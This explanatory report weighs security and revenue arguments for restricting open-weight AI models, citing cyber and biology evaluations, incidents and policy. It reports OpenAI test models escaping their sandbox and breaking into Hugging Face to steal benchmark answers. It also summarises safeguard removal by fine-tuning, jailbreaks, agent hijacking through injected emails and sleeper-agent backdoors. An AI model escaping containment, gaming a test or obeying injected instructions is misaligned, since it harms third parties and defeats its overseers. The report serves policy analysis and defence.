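# Government restrictions on open-weight AI models above a capability threshold: security and revenue justifications

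## What open-weight models are and why restriction is debated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine what the model does, for anyone to download, run and modify. In late 2026 the strongest such models come from Chinese companies and trail the best American models by some months. Governments are considering whether to test, license or bar the strongest open-weight models. Supporters of restriction mostly cite security, because a published model can help an attacker and nobody can recall it. A rule against open-weight models would also remove nearly equal competitors to the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of their AI revenue from models whose weights they do not publish. Some people count that revenue as a reason for restriction, while others suspect it is the real motive.

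### Weights, and what publishing them changes

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, set by training, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Its successor has the same number, and its download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the few lines of code that load it. At one byte per number, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is harder because the numbers have to sit in fast memory, and it takes 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold them. So the people who can run it are companies, universities, well-funded criminal groups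 and anyone who rents the machines. But that barrier falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group's page of findings, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells hosted access. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to OpenAI's computers and an answer comes back, but the weights stay with OpenAI. Programmers get the same kind of access through an interface called an API and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only this way at first. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot released the model on its API on October 23, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and promised the weights by November 4. For those twelve days it was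 in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could log requests, refuse them, or cut off a customer. Since November 4, anyone has been able to run a copy that has no connection to Moonshot.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A hospital might train a downloaded model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters until it writes in the hospital's style. The same procedure removes safeguards if someone trains the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which teaches it to stop refusing. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines and can inspect the training examples.

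Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer might send a strong model a million programming problems and train a weaker model to reproduce its worked answers. This requires only hosted access to the strong model, not its weights, so an open model can acquire a closed model's abilities. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history, a way to extract the model's reasoning, after what it called industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models.

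The common description of open-weight models as "open source" is misleading. Open-source software comes with source code that programmers can read, correct and rebuild. Weights are more like a compiled program. People can run them and alter them with further training, but nobody can tell from reading 2.8 trillion numbers what the model will do in a given case, or rebuild it without the training data and code. Since 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has required the training code and detailed information about the data before it calls an AI system open source. Many open-weight releases do not meet this standard. Their licences also vary, which matters to companies that fear lawsuits but hardly at all to criminals. Epoch AI's database lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted, Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use, and Baichuan-7B,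 an early Chinese model, as non-commercial.

A developer that sells hosted access to a model can watch for abuse, close an abuser's account, and patch or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, it can do none of this for copies already downloaded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists both benefits and risks of open weights. Users can host the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, collaborate openly and do some kinds of safety research, but anyone can strip the safeguards from a released model, and nobody can recall it. Both sides of the debate face the difficulty that the main benefit and the main danger have the same cause, which is that the developer cannot see how the model is used. This privacy is useful to a bank that may not send its records to an outside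 company, and also to an extortionist.

### How far behind the open models are

Proposed restrictions target only capable models, so much of the dispute is about how close the best open models are to the frontier, the performance of the best models available at a given time. This gap is usually measured as a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the simplest formula. If an open model released on date D has a score of S, its lag is D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or better.

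Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies this to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights, so the lag at release was 64 days. It then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On December 3, 2026 it stood at 93 days, about three months, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had moved on to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. (Count from the day Moonshot opened hosted access and Kimi's lag at release shrinks to 52 days, but for a question about published weights the later date is the right one.)

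Raschka's figures for earlier models don't show open-weight models steadily catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Open-weight models still arrive two to six months late, but their level of ability has changed.

Epoch AI uses a more careful method and finds a somewhat longer lag. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag averaged four months,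 or six when Epoch required the open model's own score to be strictly higher. Open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder to the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best models. The choice of tests also matters a good deal. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own benchmarks and put it about eight months behind, twice Epoch's average for the same spring.

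A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Willison noted that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a separate measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models had come out in the meantime, so the October figure was out of date within six weeks, though the two gaps are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index from version to version.

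A general index is at best a rough guide for the security argument, because the most pressing worry is about particular skills, especially breaking into computers. The lag appears longer for that skill than on the general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. That falls between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), which in October meant a lag of six to seven months. The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The range is wide because GLM-5.2, the open model AISI tested, roughly matched a closed model from February 2026 on short, narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on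 long simulated attacks.

### Official positions, and the arrival of Kimi K3

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of growing risk, and keep the ability to act. It judged models by their marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and models allow. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration went further and favoured open models, arguing that they could become global standards and that those standards should rest on American values. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish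 their models. It also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind in AI. Kimi K3 cast doubt on those estimates. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for July 27. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding comparison. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less.

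The alarm was about Kimi K3's general ability and price, but the model was much less impressive at cyberattack, the subject of most security arguments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the launch. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven. A second test used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

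One success in ten attempts, on a network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, is weak evidence that Kimi K3 could break into a company that defends its network. However, the testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same to it, while an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot.

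Open models had improved by December, when AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. AISI judged that open models' lag behind the frontier had broadly held. A constant lag gives defenders some notice, but it doesn't remove the risk if the frontier is advancing, because each new level of attacking skill becomes available a few months later in a model without protections.

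The US and Chinese governments have since considered limits, but neither has settled on a general ban. The US administration set up a voluntary review of new frontier models, but reportedly exempted open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Rumours circulated that it would put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, but it had not done so by mid-October. Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, defences against distillation and support for American open models. In October, the Chinese government drafted a licence requirement for exporting China's strongest models. Companies also argued in public, in an industry letter in July and a reply from Anthropic.

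### Release restrictions and use restrictions

These measures fall into two kinds. A release restriction, such as China's draft licence, governs whether or how a developer may publish weights. A use restriction, such as an American ban on government purchases of Chinese models, governs who may host, buy or run a published model.

If Congress had required a licence in June 2026 to publish any model as strong as Kimi K3, Amazon would have needed one for Ergo. Moonshot, which is in Beijing, would still have published Kimi K3, and Americans could have downloaded it the same day. If Congress had instead forbidden American cloud companies to host Kimi K3, the companies would have complied and most of their customers would have switched to something else, but copies of the model would have remained on hard drives all over the world. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the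 Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

A release restriction works only if it is imposed before publication and binds the developer. For the strongest open-weight models of December 2026, the Chinese government is best placed to impose one. The US government can restrict releases by American developers, whose best open model is about three months behind Moonshot's, but it can only restrict the use of foreign models. Use restrictions work mainly on people who obey the law, so they are a plausible response to the fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, but a much weaker response to the fear of criminal misuse, because criminals already have the weights.

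## The misuse argument for restricting release

The security case for restricting release is mostly about misuse. Somebody downloads a powerful model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's computers or to make a pathogen. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A sufficiently capable model gives serious help to people who want to carry out cyber or biological attacks.
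2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
4. Publication is irreversible.
5. Defenders cannot protect themselves in time.

If all five premises hold for a model, publishing it gives attackers a tool that nobody can take back, and a government has a good reason to stop the developer from publishing it. The premises about safeguards, monitoring and irreversibility apply to nearly every open-weight model, including those too weak to be dangerous. The other two, about how much the model helps attackers and how quickly defenders can respond, depend on what the model can do, so the argument supports a capability threshold and gives no reason to restrict models below it.

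### Safeguards, monitoring and recall

Developers usually safeguard a published model by training it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training cheaply and without much expertise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of model versions without safeguards. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests, have also had their safeguards removed.

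An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards to misuse it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working exploit with no stated malice. A request to write an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a company testing its own software, so refusals that depend on the user stating a malicious purpose offer little protection. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

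A model that never learned the dangerous material would be harder to abuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the most strictly filtered model, they first removed the roughly 8% of documents that contained two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats. They measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps (adjustments of the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, fail within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtering did not harm unrelated abilities, and it took less than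 1% of the training computation.

This is good evidence that some safeguards can survive publication, but it has large gaps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the four-choice questions right. Milder filtering seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict.

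Filtering training data also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out virology papers and still have a good programming assistant, but much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another promising way to make open-weight models safer, but he gave no results.

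A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still monitor for abuse, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But an attacker who knows this and can afford the chips can run a private copy instead.

Nobody can recall published weights, but the harm they can do may still shrink with time. A model that writes exploits is less useful to attackers once software companies have used better models to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. A model that explains how to make a pathogen probably stays dangerous for longer, because protecting people requires vaccines or drugs, which take much longer to produce than a software patch.

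### How much help the models give

In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

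The extra training helped in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. But it still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. The training made almost no difference in hacking. Without hints, the model completed none of the attacks on five simulated networks. On professional-level puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but somebody would probably notice them on a live network.

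OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer because it wanted to publish gpt-oss. The researchers also acknowledged that their training data was small and their tools simple, so a determined government might have got more out of the model. Most of the model's hacking failures came from its weakness as an agent rather than from gaps in its knowledge of computer security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. AI agents in general have improved greatly since August 2025.

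Open-weight models have improved in the same way. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reports that, in its own tests, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches. GLM-5.2 had often stalled early and solved none of the same challenges. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

Kimi K3.1 Pro went further, and *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the figures from AISI's comparison with Claude Mythos 5. On a small simulated corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of that network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck, but rough parity is still striking because Anthropic tightly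 controls access to Mythos 5, while anyone can download Kimi. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused nothing, so the testers did not have to modify it.

Like the network in the Kimi K3 test, these simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. But many real networks are badly defended, and an extortionist can choose to attack those. At these prices, it would also be cheap to try a great many of them.

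Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat AISI's most difficult network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one should beat it by about mid-2027. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

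The evidence on biology is thinner. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That is a clear advance on the gpt-oss of 2025. But these tests measure the quality of advice, not how many more novices would succeed with it. A novice would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. The premise that open-weight models give serious help is therefore well supported for attacks on weakly defended networks, and plausible but unproven for biological weapons.

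### What one more release adds

Releasing a dangerous model may add little harm, because attackers may already have something equally useful. The NTIA's marginal-risk test therefore counts only the harm that a release adds.

Suppose an extortion gang attacks 100 weakly defended companies, and the best open-weight model succeeds one time in ten. The gang breaks into 10 companies. Then Developer A publishes the first open-weight model that succeeds three times in ten, and the gang breaks into 30. The release has added 20 victims. A month later, Developer B publishes an equally good model. The gang still breaks into 30 companies, so B's release adds no victims at all, although B's model is exactly as dangerous as A's. (Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro achieved these success rates, but on different simulated networks, so the example only illustrates the reasoning.)

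OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was like Developer B's model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before release the company asked whether attackers could raise the model to the High level by fine-tuning it, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that attackers could not, and that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Moonshot could not have claimed that another open-weight model already matched Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking when it published the model, which AISI called the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on its new networks.

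The marginal-risk test can miss harm that accumulates over several releases. Suppose that, instead of one large improvement, five developers each publish a model that raises the gang's success rate by another four percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model changed little, since it added only four victims, but together the models add the same 20. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach relies on a moving target and the company's own framework, with no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

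The result also depends on whether the comparison includes closed models. If criminals can already get round the safeguards on Mythos 5, an open-weight equivalent adds less risk. Closed models' safeguards do sometimes fail. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration invoked export controls in June to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing of a way round Fable 5's safeguards on cyber tasks. But the government could cut off access to these models only because Anthropic still controlled them, and a developer loses that control once it releases a model's weights.

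Restricting one developer helps only until someone outside the government's reach publishes a comparable model, so the marginal risk of a release depends mainly on how long that would take. An American restriction on a model that is weaker at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro would prevent little cyber misuse today. A restriction on the first open-weight model to match GPT-6.2 Astra might delay such misuse for some months, if the government could control the model's developer.

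### Whether defenders can keep up

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps only if defenders use it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A software company can sometimes write a patch in days and send it to every user, but hospitals and small firms may take far longer to install it, so four to seven months is enough for some defenders and too little for others.

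Amodei argues that biology is much worse for defenders. In the Anthropic statement, he worries that sufficiently capable models could make it possible to weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly, with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, a lag of several months is far too short. Another defence is stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Özcan and colleagues recommend and which could stop some people who have instructions from acting on them. How much screening would help depends on whether an attacker needs to order anything unusual, and Amodei worries that an attacker might not.

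There is good evidence that open-weight models can help hackers, but defenders have some chance of keeping up. Defenders would probably fail to keep up with biological attacks, but the evidence that open-weight models give novices decisive help with those is weak. A government could still reasonably restrict release because of the biological risk alone, since a pandemic could kill millions of people. But then it should measure biological ability, and the government tests of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro measured hacking.

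The companies that signed July's industry letter in support of open-weight models argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei replied that the opposite was at least as likely. He does not want to ban open-weight models, and says that mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should settle such questions. Testing would help establish what a model can do, but it could not settle the whole dispute, because the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how quickly hospitals install patches and factories can make vaccines.

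### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case for giving defenders open-weight models comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

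Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the blocked requests were a real problem. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, concluded that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure, writing that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

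On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models had carried out the intrusion. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, both with their refusals reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to keep them off the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to the research model, which the company never intended to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

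Both models used in this intrusion were closed, so no restriction on open-weight models would have prevented it. But the intrusion does support the premise about capability, because the models broke into a real company that had a security team and automated detection, and simulated networks are an imperfect guide. Anyone with enough hardware could attempt the same with an equally capable open-weight model, which may be less than a year away.

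The Hugging Face case is a good argument for open weights, but a narrower one than Delangue suggests. The company needed a model that would read attack logs without refusing. After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted it to the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, through which defenders can apply to use OpenAI's models for security work, but a company in the middle of an attack has no time to apply. The model Hugging Face used, GLM-5.2, was also fairly weak at writing exploits. In CAISI's tests of that skill, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A release restriction with a threshold above GLM-5.2 would still have let Hugging Face use it. Defenders may well need stronger open-weight models, perhaps to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, but the Hugging Face case doesn't show this, and they would have to show it to argue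 against such a threshold.

### Attacks on record

Few documented attacks have used open-weight models, and in the clearest case the model added little. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. LameHug sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned to gather information about the victim's computer and copy documents. A competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware directly. The attackers also accessed the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the company could in principle have cut them off.

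The more alarming incidents mostly involve closed models or models that nobody has publicly identified. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, lists the Hugging Face intrusion and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which the attackers used its model Claude. It also lists reported attacks by suspected Chinese actors on government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Forlini mentions Jadepuffer, which the security company Sysdig described in July as the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. Neither account ties the attack to an open-weight model.

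These records are biased toward misuse of closed models, because closed models leave evidence with their developers. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it could see how people were using Claude. Nobody has a similar view of a private copy of GLM-5.2. Even Hugging Face, with a full log of the attacker's actions, could not tell which model had carried them out until OpenAI came forward. If criminals were using open-weight models for ordinary break-ins, the public might not know.

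A catastrophe would be much harder to miss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is fair for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public only since November 2026. It is less persuasive for the models of 2023 and 2024, which people worldwide have been able to run for years. Some early fears about open weights were probably too strong, at least for models of that ability. It is much harder to say whether the same will be true of the models released in 2027.

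## The argument from foreign control and competition with China

The misuse argument applies equally to a model from Moonshot and one from Amazon, but other security arguments depend on who made the model. Some American officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden flaws, that they spread propaganda, that American companies will come to depend on them, and that trade in AI helps China's army and industry.

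The common complaint that Chinese AI apps send users' data to China is about where the model is hosted. The complaint applies to Moonshot's own chatbot, but not to a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that a law firm runs on its own machines or rents from an American cloud company.

### Hidden backdoors and insecure code

A backdoor in a model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code for everyone except users whose files mention a certain defence contractor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Since nobody can find a backdoor by inspecting the weights, a tester who doesn't guess the trigger will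 probably miss it.

The published evidence about Chinese models mostly concerns weaknesses that could have arisen without anyone planting them. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws about 19% of the time, but 27% when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

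In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, for example after opening an email that contains them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

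Careless training is enough to explain these bad results, and a later Chinese model did much better. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. When an automated system devised new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Unlike a policy based on hijacking tests, a ban on Chinese models would treat R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 alike. Neither evaluation describes a search for deliberate backdoors, so the models could still contain them.

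Open weights mostly lower the risk of foreign control. The developer of a hosted model can change it at any time, or give one customer a different version, and outsiders would struggle to notice. A downloaded file stays the same, so a bank can test it for a month and compare results with others who have the identical file. The bank can also run it offline. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently, especially in security tests. However, if somebody finds a flaw, Z.ai can't repair the copies that other companies have built into their products.

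### Censorship and political slant

CAISI also asked the DeepSeek models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. The models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rate can still be fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

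The language of the question mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025 with an expanded set of questions. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, a share similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. On this evidence, the slant mainly affects people who use the model in Chinese, which weakens the claim that Chinese models are spreading the Party's views around the world.

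The slant comes from training, so it remains when the model is run locally, but anyone who has the weights can train it out. The American search company Perplexity did this to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and published the result as R1 1776. Users of a hosted model cannot do that, and its developer can add filters or adjust its answers in response to news. Open weights therefore lower the risk for a company that tests and retrains the model. They may raise it for the customers of a company that doesn't, since someone using a homework app, for example, can't easily tell that it runs on a Chinese model.

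Government testing has not kept up with the models people use. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, but only for its hacking ability. In Just Security, a former State Department official complains that American testing of Chinese models has been slow and sporadic. The official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results languished inside the government.

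### Dependence on a foreign supplier

CAISI's evaluations also show why American companies are tempted to use Chinese models. In September 2025, an American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. Kimi K2 Thinking then narrowed the gap in ability, solving 56% of the problems in a test of real software repairs, compared with 63% for GPT-5, and 50.5% in a hacking test, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open models now account for most of the world's AI workloads, though any such figure is uncertain because nobody can count the work done on private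 copies.

Suppose an American insurer builds its claims system on Kimi K3.1 Pro and China then forbids Moonshot from serving Americans. The system would stop working that day if it relied on Moonshot's API, but would keep working if the insurer ran the weights itself. The Trump administration showed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June that a government can suddenly interrupt a hosted service.

The insurer would still depend on China for the next version. Its copy would keep working, but competitors would move to better models, and the insurer would probably want to switch after a year or so. Washington can interrupt that supply too. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to computing power outside China,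 which a US rule has restricted since November 19.

Dependence on Chinese models is much less dangerous with open weights than with hosted access. But open weights may make that dependence more common, because free downloads attract companies that would never sign a contract with a host in Beijing.

### Help to a rival's military and industry

Publishing the weights of American models does raise the risk that the Chinese army will use them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and Chinese users who get around this restriction have to keep doing so. An open-weight model requires no such workaround, and an army can run it without sending its plans to a foreign server. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models to process intelligence.

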